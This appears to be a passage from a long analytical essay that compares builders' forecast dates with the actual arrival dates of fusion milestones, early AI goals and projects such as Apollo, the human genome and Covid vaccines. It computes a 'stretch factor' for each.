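Driverless taxis arrived late, but nobody has built a fusion power plant. Every claim that one would be running by a certain year is still unresolved, so we can fully score only claims about intermediate steps.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as the Sun does. The most practical fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A reactor has to heat it to more than 100 million °C, which turns it into a plasma (a gas of electrically charged particles), and keep it hot and dense long enough for many nuclei to react. Some machines, such as the doughnut-shaped tokamak, hold the plasma with magnets, while others crush a pellet of fuel with lasers. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reports that the reactions also throw off fast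 neutrons that damage the machine, and that tritium barely exists in nature, so a plant burning it would have to make its own.

"Net energy" can mean very different things. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, fired 2.05 megajoules of light at a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. That was a net gain from the target, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly a hundred times what the fusion released. A power plant has to turn its heat into electricity, usually losing more than half, then run its own equipment and still have some left to sell. In April 2026 no device had produced more electricity than it consumed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*

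### Always thirty years away

Physicists have an old joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls from sixty years of briefings that the estimates grew longer. When the research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was predicted to be ten years away, and when they were thirty years old, it was predicted to be thirty years away. On the remaining-time test, the time left increases, and the predicted date slips by two years for every year that passes.

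In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke that fusion is always decades away. They collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how far off fusion was, and separated estimates for a demonstration plant, the first to supply the grid, from those for commercial plants. They concluded that the joke was "proven wrong, technically speaking". By their figures, fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years earlier, then 28.3, 27.8 and, at the time of writing, 17.8.

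| Year | Years remaining | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The wait grew by nine years in the first of these decades and barely changed in the second. In the third it fell by ten years, as it should if the forecasts are right. Over all thirty years it shortened by only a year and a half, which would mean a stretch factor of 20.

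Those four numbers are less reliable than they look. They match points on a curve that the review fitted to its 23 forecasts for a demonstration plant, rather than averages of what scientists wrote in each year. Only one of those forecasts dates from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", so the figure for 1992 depends heavily on that remark. The curve is also a parabola that peaks in 2006, and it gives absurd results outside the range of the data. Extended backwards, it has fusion arriving in the early 1980s.

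The review also fits straight lines, which are no better. The slopes aren't statistically significant (p = 0.21 for demonstration plants and 0.17 for commercial ones). If there were no trend, chance would produce slopes at least that steep about one time in five or six. One sentence also swaps the two slopes, giving a yearly drop of 0.43 for first power and 0.25 for commercial plants, while the review's table and the next sentence have them the other way round.

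About a dozen of the 45 entries merely repeat the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. One is a 2011 book that mentions "always 50 years away" to dispel the idea, yet the review counts it as a 50-year forecast. Takeda and colleagues defend this by assuming that anyone who cites such a number shares the sentiment. Gizmodo notes that Takeda is chief strategist at a Japanese fusion start-up. He does disclose the review's main limitations himself.

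Most of the jokes were counted among the commercial forecasts, so the demonstration forecasts are still usable without the curve. The eight made from 2004 to 2012 put a demonstration 29 years away on average, and the eleven from 2020 to 2022 put it 19 years away. The two groups are about thirteen years apart, so the implied date slipped from roughly 2037 to 2040. That gives a stretch factor of about 1.3, far better than the joke suggests. But most of these forecasters were commenting on the whole field, and few had to deliver a reactor by the date they gave.

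### Three government programmes

The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) estimated that a demonstration reactor would cost about $15 billion in 1978 dollars and could operate between 1993 and 2005, depending on funding and progress. It considered several rates of spending, and its reference case aimed for 1998. In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, but it never provided the money. The *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985) set the smaller goal of establishing the "scientific and technological base" for fusion energy, which nobody could put a date on.

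Since its condition failed, the 1976 plan doesn't count as late, although a reader who remembered only "1998" would have been badly misled.

ITER, a giant tokamak in southern France, has had much steadier backing. Seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, signed the agreement to build it in November 2006. It is an experiment that should release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, and it won't generate electricity. Its official dates for starting up are almost a textbook case of a flat line:

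| Schedule | Planned start | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

The last two dates are for slightly different events. The 2025 start was to be a brief test of an incomplete machine, and the new plan skips it and begins with a more complete one. A fairer measure may be the date for running on deuterium and tritium, which slipped in 2024 from 2035 to 2039. Even so, the project has taken about twice the time it first allowed for a start, and if it begins in 2034 the stretch factor will be about 2.8.

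NIF also had a firm deadline. Its managers planned to achieve ignition, a fusion reaction that heats itself and releases more energy than the laser delivers, by the end of September 2012. They failed because the fuel capsules didn't compress as evenly as the computer models had predicted. The laboratory kept working and achieved ignition in December 2022, so anyone who declared it impossible in 2013 was also wrong. The stretch factor is 3.9 if measured from March 2009, when the laser was finished, and a little over 2 if measured from 2005, when the government set up the ignition campaign.

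### What the companies promised

In October 2014 the defence company Lockheed Martin announced a reactor small enough to fit on a truck. Its project leader, Tom McGuire, expected a prototype within five years, but none has appeared.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology spinout, has a better record. In March 2018 it planned to develop a powerful new superconducting magnet in about three years, and it demonstrated the magnet after three and a half. It planned to complete SPARC, the tokamak that needs those magnets, in 2025, but later moved the start to 2027. The company's date for putting electricity on the grid has hardly moved. In 2018 the founders said it would take fifteen years, and in 2024 the company still said the early 2030s.

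Helion, a company in Washington state, has given the boldest dates. In 2014 its chief executive, David Kirtley, said he could build a reactor that breaks even on energy in three years, according to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed him. When it announced a $500 million funding round seven years later, Helion again set a goal three years away, planning to demonstrate net electricity in 2024 with its seventh prototype, Polaris (Helion, 2021). Sam Altman led the round and was Helion's executive chairman, so he counts as a builder in fusion as well as in AI. He said the team had "a clear path to net electricity" but gave no date in that statement, so it can't be judged met or missed.

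Helion's Polaris began operating only in late 2024. In July 2025 a spokesperson said the company was on track to generate electricity from it that year, according to S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025). POWER's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment* describes real progress in January 2026, when the plasma reached 150 million °C. But Scientific American reported in mid-2026 that no published results had confirmed net power.

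By then Helion had also changed the milestone. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* explains that "net" was unclear and that Polaris is meant to show that the company can convert a portion of its fusion energy into electricity. This is much easier than producing more electricity than the machine uses, because the machine recovers most of the electricity put into it. If a pulse used 100 units and returned 96, one of them from fusion, it would meet the new goal while losing four units overall. Under the scoring rules, meeting the new goal would count as a weaker form of the 2021 claim.

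The next deadline is 2028, for Orion, the plant Helion is building to supply Microsoft. Under the 2023 deal, which carries penalties for late delivery, the plant is to be online by 2028 and produce at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*. Kirtley told Fortune (2026) in February that the company was on schedule to have "first electrons to the grid in 2028". In April he said he was on track but added, "I worry about it". That summer Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that Helion had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion now promised "initial operations" that year, without defining the term. A Helion director told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach 50 megawatts in 2028.

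The 2023 deal already allowed Helion until 2029 to reach full power, so that last admission matters less than the vaguer wording about 2028. If Orion is connected to the grid that year but supplies no power, Helion may be able to say it kept its date. In October, iXBT's *Helion получила $175 млн на полупроводники* (2026) reported that the company was still hurrying to begin supplying Microsoft by 2028.

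Some physicists doubt the design can ever work. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. John Slough, whose research led to Helion but who has since split with the company, thinks slamming the plasmas together so fast makes them unstable. Kirtley replies that the pulses end before the instabilities can grow. Outsiders can't settle this because Helion publishes very little data.

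| Builder | Claim | Deadline | Reached | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, November 2006 | Machine starts up | End of 2016 | Open | Above 1.9 |
| NIF, March 2009 | Ignition | September 2012 | December 2022 | 3.9 |
| Lockheed Martin, October 2014 | Prototype reactor | October 2019 | Open | Above 2.4 |
| Commonwealth, March 2018 | New magnet works | March 2021 | September 2021 | 1.2 |
| Commonwealth, September 2021 | SPARC complete | End of 2025 | Open | Above 1.2 |
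| Helion, summer 2014 | Reactor breaks even | Summer 2017 | Open | Above 4.0 |
| Helion, November 2021 | Net electricity | End of 2024 | Open | Above 1.6 |

Five of the seven claims are still open, so the median is at least 1.9. The magnet has the lowest score, and it was the only milestone a company could test on a bench without first building a reactor.

As a group, fusion companies are still confident about the next decade. The Fusion Industry Association surveys them every year, and in July 2026, 71% of 56 companies expected the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) takes this as growing confidence, because just over two-thirds gave a similar answer in 2021. But in 2025 the figure was 84%, as World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* reported,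 so it has probably dropped recently. (The questions may have differed slightly, and companies join and leave the survey.)

The industry's nearer dates will be a better test than the 2030s, which span a whole decade. The Fusion Industry Association (2024) presented a timeline in which companies would prove the science in the mid-2020s and operate pilot plants in the early 2030s. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, says a plant will "never" be connected to the grid in the next five to ten years, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*.

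### The trend that stopped

Fusion researchers had better evidence for their optimism than Musk had for his, because one measure of their progress improved remarkably fast for about thirty years.

That number is the *triple product*, which multiplies the plasma's density n, its temperature T and its confinement time τ. The confinement time measures how quickly the plasma loses heat. It is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat escapes. The triple product matters because of a simple balance. When deuterium and tritium fuse, about a fifth of the energy stays in the plasma and heats it. Between roughly 100 and 200 million °C, the two sides of the balance are

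self-heating per cubic metre ≈ C × n²T²

heat lost per cubic metre = 3nT ÷ τ

where C is a constant that depends on the fuel. The plasma keeps itself hot when the first is at least as large as the second, which means

nTτ ≥ 3 ÷ C ≈ 3 × 10²¹

in the units that physicists use (thousands of electronvolts × seconds ÷ cubic metres). Doubling any one of the three brings a machine as much closer to ignition as doubling either of the others.

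From the late 1960s to the 1990s, the best triple product doubled about every two years, as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. It rose more than ten thousandfold. In 1996 the Japanese tokamak JT-60U reached about 1.5 × 10²¹, half the threshold. Someone extending the line would have expected ignition conditions by about 1998. (The real gap was larger, because JT-60U's plasma was hotter than the range in which the formula works.)

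Nearly thirty years later, no magnetic machine had beaten that record. NIF's laser shots have, but they hold the fuel together for only about a tenth of a billionth of a second. Tokamaks had improved largely through larger size and stronger magnets. The three machines that led the field in the 1990s were all designed in the 1970s. Their obvious successor was ITER, which cost more than any one country would pay, and its partners did not agree to build it until 2006. Researchers learned a great deal in the meantime, including how to hold plasmas for minutes instead of seconds, but this hardly raised the triple product.

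Extending a measured trend, as people now do with AI, assumes that whatever drives the trend will continue. Fusion's trend was driven by a supply of new machines, and the doublings stopped when new machines stopped arriving.

### Was fusion just underfunded?

Many fusion researchers would say this proves that the dates failed because nobody paid for them. They have a good case. US spending on magnetic fusion peaked around the start of the 1980s and had fallen by more than half in real terms by the late 1990s. The 1976 plan had warned that with too little money a demonstration reactor might never be built. The triple product also stalled just when the next big machine should have been under construction.

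But a lack of money doesn't explain the other misses. NIF's builders got their laser and still reached ignition ten years late. Helion raised $500 million to finish Polaris and still missed its date. ITER's partners have kept paying as its cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. That rise also casts doubt on the 1976 plan, whose $15 billion estimate came from people who wanted to build the reactor. Even if Congress had paid in full, the programme might well have needed several times as much and still missed 1998.

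My best guess is that funding explains much of the lost time between 1980 and 2006, and rather little of what has happened since.

Even where underfunding caused the missed date, it only partly excuses the forecast. A minister in 1976 who wanted to know when fusion would arrive had to predict whether Congress would keep funding the work for twenty years, and the physicists who wrote the plan had no special insight into that.

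## Dates given by the founders of AI, 1955 to 1990

Fusion researchers can blame some of their missed dates on budget cuts by Congress. The first AI researchers began giving dates when their field had little funding to cut, and their earliest claim comes from a funding request for $14,000.

### One summer at Dartmouth

In August 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month research project for ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. The four men wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in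 a summer.

Nobody can score the Dartmouth claim, because an outsider couldn't check whether an advance was significant, and because the claim depended on the scientists working together, which they didn't. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006) that the foundation paid only half the money, and that people came at different times and stuck to their own research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon impressed everyone with a program that proved theorems in logic, but they had brought it with them.

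McCarthy had a bolder hope for his own work. He hoped that by the summer of 1956 he would have a model of a thinking machine "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer", as quoted by Hertog. This has no score either, because it was a hope rather than a forecast. Fifty years later, he wrote that human-level AI still needed new ideas.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

In a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, Simon predicted that four things would happen within ten years, by November 1967. The speech was later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

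| Claim | Reached | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | May 1997 | 3.9 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important theorem | October 1996 | 3.9 |
| Critics find real aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1990s, arguably | About 4 |
| Most theories in psychology are computer programs, or statements about them | Open | Above 6.9 |

The chess date is the firmest. Garry Kasparov, then the champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's Deep Blue in May 1997, 29 and a half years after the predicted date. No computer has held the title, because only people can compete for it, and Simon had allowed for that by adding "unless the rules bar it from competition". A literal reader could therefore argue that the prediction was never tested.

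The date for the theorem is more debatable. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem. Using that date would give a factor of 1.9, but people had proposed the theorem and devised the proof. The 1996 date is for a program by William McCune that proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years. A person had still posed the question, so a strict scorer would choose a later date.

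Whether Simon's prediction about music came true depends on which critics one asks. By the 1990s David Cope's software was writing persuasive imitations of Bach. But Simon mentioned in the same speech that a competent judge already found the music of the University of Illinois's computer "aesthetically interesting", so he was predicting a fairly modest step. Psychologists still put most of their theories in words, not in the computer programs Simon predicted.

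Some people doubted the chess prediction straight away. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes one who had read about the program behind it and laughed, because he "knew too much about chess".

### Claims about general intelligence

Simon's most famous prediction was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original texts, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980. The prediction has still not come true, so its stretch factor is above 3.2.

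Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the surrounding passage lists jobs that people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But Simon was applying the economic idea of comparative advantage, which holds that people keep the work where machines' lead is smallest, even if machines are better at everything. So the list doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do, although it has proved much more accurate than his date.

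Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". This prediction can't be scored because he said "may". In 1967 he wrote more definitely that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997, and the problem has already taken more than 1.9 times as long as he predicted. If AGI arrives soon, as some people expect, the final factor would be about 2.

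Minsky may never have made the prediction he is best known for. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted him as expecting a machine as intelligent as the average person in three to eight years. Other researchers supposedly found that a little wishful and asked for fifteen years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up".

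There are good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, one of the creators of the robot Shakey, said that Darrach had never seen the demonstrations he described. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". If the quotation were genuine, its stretch factor would now be about 7, the worst in Minsky's record, but a fair scorer would leave it out.

Minsky said that at the time he really shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser couldn't find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. In 1977 McCarthy said it would take five to 500 years and that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". That forecast can't be proved wrong before 2477, but its range is too wide for a ministry to plan a training budget around.

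The British mathematician I. J. Good gave enough dates to apply the remaining-time test. In 1962 he guessed that machines able to design better machines, and so set off an explosion in science, would arrive in 1978. In 1970 he guessed that a machine far cleverer than any person would arrive in 1994, give or take ten years. The two milestones differ slightly, but his predicted wait grew from 16 years to 24. His date slipped by two years for every year that passed, the same rate as in Turchi's account of fusion.

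These men were more optimistic than their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty. (Most early papers on AI gave no date at all.)

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

By the 1980s people in AI had mostly stopped predicting when machines would reach human level. Muehlhauser found a collection that contains only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992. In 1982 Minsky called AI "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*.

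Companies were excited about *expert systems*, narrower programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Japan's government was more ambitious. In 1981 it announced the Fifth Generation, a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers, and work began in 1982. The engineers built fast machines for logical reasoning, but the AI failed in situations its programmers hadn't foreseen. "Intelligent" is too vague to score, so a scorer has to pick one of the abilities the planners wanted. If the scorer picks conversation in ordinary language and counts ChatGPT, the milestone came in November 2022, for a stretch factor of about 4. ChatGPT relies on neural networks trained on text, a method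 quite unlike Japan's.

Several achievements predicted within ten years took about forty, but this apparent pattern depends on the choice of milestones. Anyone choosing them now already knows the outcomes, and could pick others that put the actual time at two or seven times the prediction instead of four. The chess milestone is the only one that needs little interpretation.

### Why small successes misled them

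The founders had working programs and assumed that larger versions would solve larger problems. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's evidence. One program had learned to tell an O from an A, another designed small electric motors, another played decent checkers, and several played chess at a basic level. Simon warned that such examples were "still very few", then predicted that a computer would become world chess champion.

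These programs worked largely by search, trying possible steps and keeping the ones that led somewhere. If each step offers b choices and a solution takes d steps, then

possibilities to check = b^d

The number of steps is in the exponent, so a slightly longer problem can take vastly more work. Researchers call this the *combinatorial explosion*. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average. For a computer that checks 1,000 positions a second, which would have been very fast in 1957, looking ahead costs this much:

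| Moves ahead, counting both players | Positions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 1 second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 21 days |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 71 years |

A researcher who saw the program look two moves ahead might think that eight was a matter of a little more engineering.

The founders knew about the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy and colleagues wrote in 1955 that trying every answer in order was inefficient, and at Dartmouth in 1956 Minsky proposed a geometry program that would avoid much of the explosion by trying to prove only statements that were true in a diagram. The founders were relying on heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring most of the possibilities. While watching a colleague present a chess program that summer, McCarthy thought of a shortcut now called alpha-beta pruning, which skips any line of play that can't change the final choice.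 At best, it cuts the number of positions to examine from b^d to about 2 × b^(d/2), where b is the number of moves available in each position and d is the number of moves searched ahead. With 35 moves per position and 1,000 positions examined a second, looking eight moves ahead would then take 50 minutes instead of 71 years.

That is a huge saving, but the work still grows exponentially. Each extra move multiplies it by about 6 instead of 35. Deep Blue checked around 200 million positions a second, 200,000 times as many as the imaginary computer above, and with perfect pruning that would let it search only about seven moves further. The Dartmouth proposers had thought the main obstacle was writing good programs rather than the speed and memory of computers, but chess also required about forty years of hardware improvements.

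The founders also misjudged which abilities were hard. Simon thought that everything interesting in cognition took longer than the tenth of a second people need to recognise their mothers. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* recounts that seeing and walking through a crowd turned out to be harder for machines than algebra. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, attacked the belief that any improvement in a program was a step towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Muehlhauser judges that Hubert's 1965 critique was mostly right, but AI researchers hardly answered it.

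### What happened to the funding

These disappointments led governments to cut research funding. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government a scathing assessment of AI, and the government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

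American military funding for AI fell at about the same time. Missed predictions were one reason. Another was that Congress had told the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to fund work with a clear military purpose instead of basic research. Historians disagree about how bad this first "AI winter" was. According to Muehlhauser, Nils Nilsson, who helped build Shakey and later wrote a history of the field, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

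At the height of the expert-systems boom, some of the older researchers grew nervous. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion held in 1984. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it by imagining that in five years DARPA's new programme would collapse "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", Japan would give up, every start-up would fail and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said he didn't think this, or even a milder version, was very likely. DARPA's representative on the panel expected government money to continue.

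A second AI winter began about five years later. When Melanie Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Even McDermott, a worried insider who had described the danger well, was too optimistic, because he thought it improbable.

### How far this record applies to AI executives

Simon was an academic speaking at a banquet and had no shares to sell, so his dates are some of the best evidence that builders can predict success years too early without a commercial motive. Roger Schank, another Yale researcher on the 1984 panel, described an even clearer case. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him privately that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that the problems were fun and that he thought he could solve them in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them", he told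 the audience. He had no investor to impress in that conversation, so his estimate looks like an example of the planning fallacy.

Money did matter to some of the others. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said that when funding was scarce researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Those researchers wanted grants, while a modern executive may be raising billions of dollars. If promotion pushes dates earlier, today's dates could miss by more than Simon's did for that reason alone.

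The founders also had only a handful of programs as evidence and no series of measurements showing how quickly programs were improving, whereas today's executives can point to years of test results. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by Simon's factor of 3.9 would therefore treat two very different kinds of forecast as the same. But the executives' results still cover only particular tasks, and in forecasting AGI they generalize to nearly all tasks, as Simon and Minsky did.

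People who were close to the work but hadn't made the promises judged them rather well. Charniak and the chess player who laughed both knew the problems in detail. Some doubters must have been wrong about other things, but nobody has much reason to retell their stories.

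## Technologies that arrived on or before their builders' dates

Many scientists doubted in 1990 that anyone could sequence human DNA in fifteen years, but the Human Genome Project finished more than two years early. The builders of the Moon rocket, the atomic bomb and the first Covid vaccines also roughly met a date they had given, though the Moon and bomb programmes had missed earlier dates.

### The Moon landing

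In May 1961, Kennedy asked the country to land a man on the Moon and bring him back "before this decade is out" (*Excerpt from the 'Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs'*, 1961). The Apollo 11 crew splashed down on 24 July 1969, five months before the decade ended. Under the scoring rules, though, Kennedy was setting a goal, and the date included extra time. NASA first aimed for 1967, but its administrator, James Webb, suggested the end of the decade to allow two more years for problems, according to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*.

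NASA made its real forecast later, in a letter to Kennedy that Webb signed in October 1962. The letter put the chance of landing by NASA's target of late 1967 at "no better than fifty-fifty" and called the odds of landing within the decade "excellent" (NASA, 1962). The stretch factor is 1.3 for the 1967 date and 0.9 for the end of the decade, and both results fit Webb's odds. Webb explained that NASA had picked the difficult 1967 date to keep people working hard, and that nobody should treat it as a certain forecast.

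Even the later date was in danger. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* recounts that George Mueller, who took over human spaceflight in 1963, calculated that at the existing pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. He cut the number of uncrewed Saturn V test flights from six to three and had engineers test all the rocket's stages at once instead of one by one. In the end NASA flew only two uncrewed tests. The lunar module wasn't ready until summer 1969, and more money probably wouldn't have helped, because its designers had basic technical problems to solve.

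### The human genome

The original plan for the Human Genome Project, NIH and the Department of Energy's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), projected spending about $200 million a year for roughly fifteen years. Congress heard that the work would be finished by the end of 2005. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) announced completion on 14 April 2003, at a cost of $2.7 billion instead of the expected $3 billion. Counting from the official start in October 1990, the stretch factor is 0.8.

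In May 1998 Craig Venter's company, later called Celera, said it would produce its own version of the human genome sequence four years before the public Human Genome Project's deadline. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* (1998) reported that the public project's leaders said they weren't in a race, but then moved their own dates forward, promising a rough draft by the end of 2001 and the full sequence by the end of 2003. They finished both early.

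The Human Genome Project's finished sequence still had nearly 400 gaps, in stretches that no machine of the time could read reliably. The project aimed to sequence 95% of the part of the genome that contains genes, and it reached 99%. But about 8% of the whole genome stayed unfinished until 2022, when *The complete sequence of a human genome* filled it in for every chromosome except Y. A scorer who takes "the human genome" literally would therefore mark the 1990 claim as met in a weaker form and give the full version a stretch factor of 2.1.

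### The Covid vaccines

In March 2020 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, told Goldman Sachs that a vaccine was unlikely to be on general sale for at least 12 to 18 months, but that it was "possible" some people could have it under emergency rules that autumn, according to Fierce Biotech's *Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine could reach healthcare workers this fall* (2020). American regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine on 18 December, three days before the end of astronomical autumn. Because Bancel had only called this "possible", the claim can't be scored as met or missed.

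Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) hedged in the same way in April, announcing the "potential" to supply millions of doses by the end of the year. On 5 May they said more firmly that their programme "should allow production of millions of vaccine doses in 2020". Their first American shipment, of about 2.9 million doses, went out in mid-December, which gives a stretch factor of 0.9.

Outside experts expected a longer wait. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 28 vaccine specialists in June and July 2020 for *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*. The specialists' median guess was that the public could get a vaccine in September or October 2021. Every American adult was eligible by 19 April that year.

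The companies' shorter-term forecasts didn't all come true. At the end of November 2020, Moderna expected to have 20 million doses available in the United States by New Year, according to the American Hospital Association's *Moderna to apply for FDA emergency use authorization for COVID-19 vaccine candidate* (2020). Moderna's testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021) puts the actual figure at 17.8 million. At its pace over the following weeks, the company would have reached 20 million within about five days.

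AstraZeneca did much worse. It expected to make 30 million doses for Britain by September 2020, according to *Cardiovascular Complications Associated with COVID-19 and Potential Therapeutic Strategies*, but British regulators didn't authorise its vaccine until 30 December.

### Chips, the atomic bomb and the jumbo jet

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, saw that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted ten more doublings, from about 60 components to 65,000 by 1975. He later recalled that the industry managed about nine, a stretch factor of 1.1.

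American chipmakers began writing joint roadmaps in 1992 so that the suppliers of their machines and materials would know what to prepare. The 1994 edition projected chips with features 0.13 microns wide for 2004, and such chips went on sale in 2001. The roadmaps probably helped cause this, since they gave any company that feared falling behind a published date to beat. But the 2001 edition projected that processors would run at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010. Desktop chips still ran below 4 gigahertz that year because faster ones got too hot.

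The earliest dated estimate for the atomic bomb came from a British government committee code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The Americans tested one on 16 July 1945, for a stretch factor of 1.6. In December 1942 the committee overseeing the Manhattan Project told President Roosevelt there was a small chance of a bomb by June 1944, a somewhat better chance by January 1945 and a good chance in the first half of 1945. The test came sixteen days after the end of that last period. Two weeks before this second estimate, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which the MAUD scientists had only been able to study through calculation.

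The Boeing 747 is the commercial case. In April 1966, before Boeing had finished the design or built a factory big enough to assemble the plane, it agreed to deliver the first one to Pan Am by the end of 1969. Pan Am received its aircraft that December, though Boeing had borrowed so heavily that it nearly went bankrupt.

| Builder | Claim | Deadline | Reached | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
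| NASA, October 1962 | Moon landing, even odds at best | End of 1967 | July 1969 | 1.3 |
| NASA, October 1962 | Moon landing, "excellent" odds | End of 1969 | July 1969 | 0.9 |
| Genome project, 1990 | Human DNA sequenced | End of 2005 | April 2003, with gaps | 0.8 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech, May 2020 | Millions of doses | End of 2020 | December 2020 | 0.9 |
| Moore, April 1965 | 65,000 components on a chip | 1975 | About 1976 | 1.1 |
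| US chipmakers, 1994 | 0.13-micron chips | 2004 | 2001 | 0.7 |
| Manhattan Project, December 1942 | Bomb, "good" chance | June 1945 | July 1945 | 1.0 |
| Boeing, April 1966 | First 747 delivered | End of 1969 | December 1969 | 1.0 |

### Builders who were too pessimistic

In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. They flew in December 1903, which gives a stretch factor of about 0.05. Wilbur said the mistake had made him avoid predictions ever since. This is weaker evidence than a document from 1901 would be, because the prediction was a private remark after a discouraging season with their gliders, and Wilbur was retelling it seven years later, when he was famous and it made a good story.

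Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of its day, told Wired in 2014 that a machine might beat the top human players in ten years. It took less than two. Coulom was guessing when anyone would manage it, not promising to do it himself by that date.

Solar power is a well-known example of forecasts that were too cautious, mostly made by outsiders. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections, made by energy modellers, of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, costs would have fallen by about a quarter over the decade, but they fell by four-fifths.

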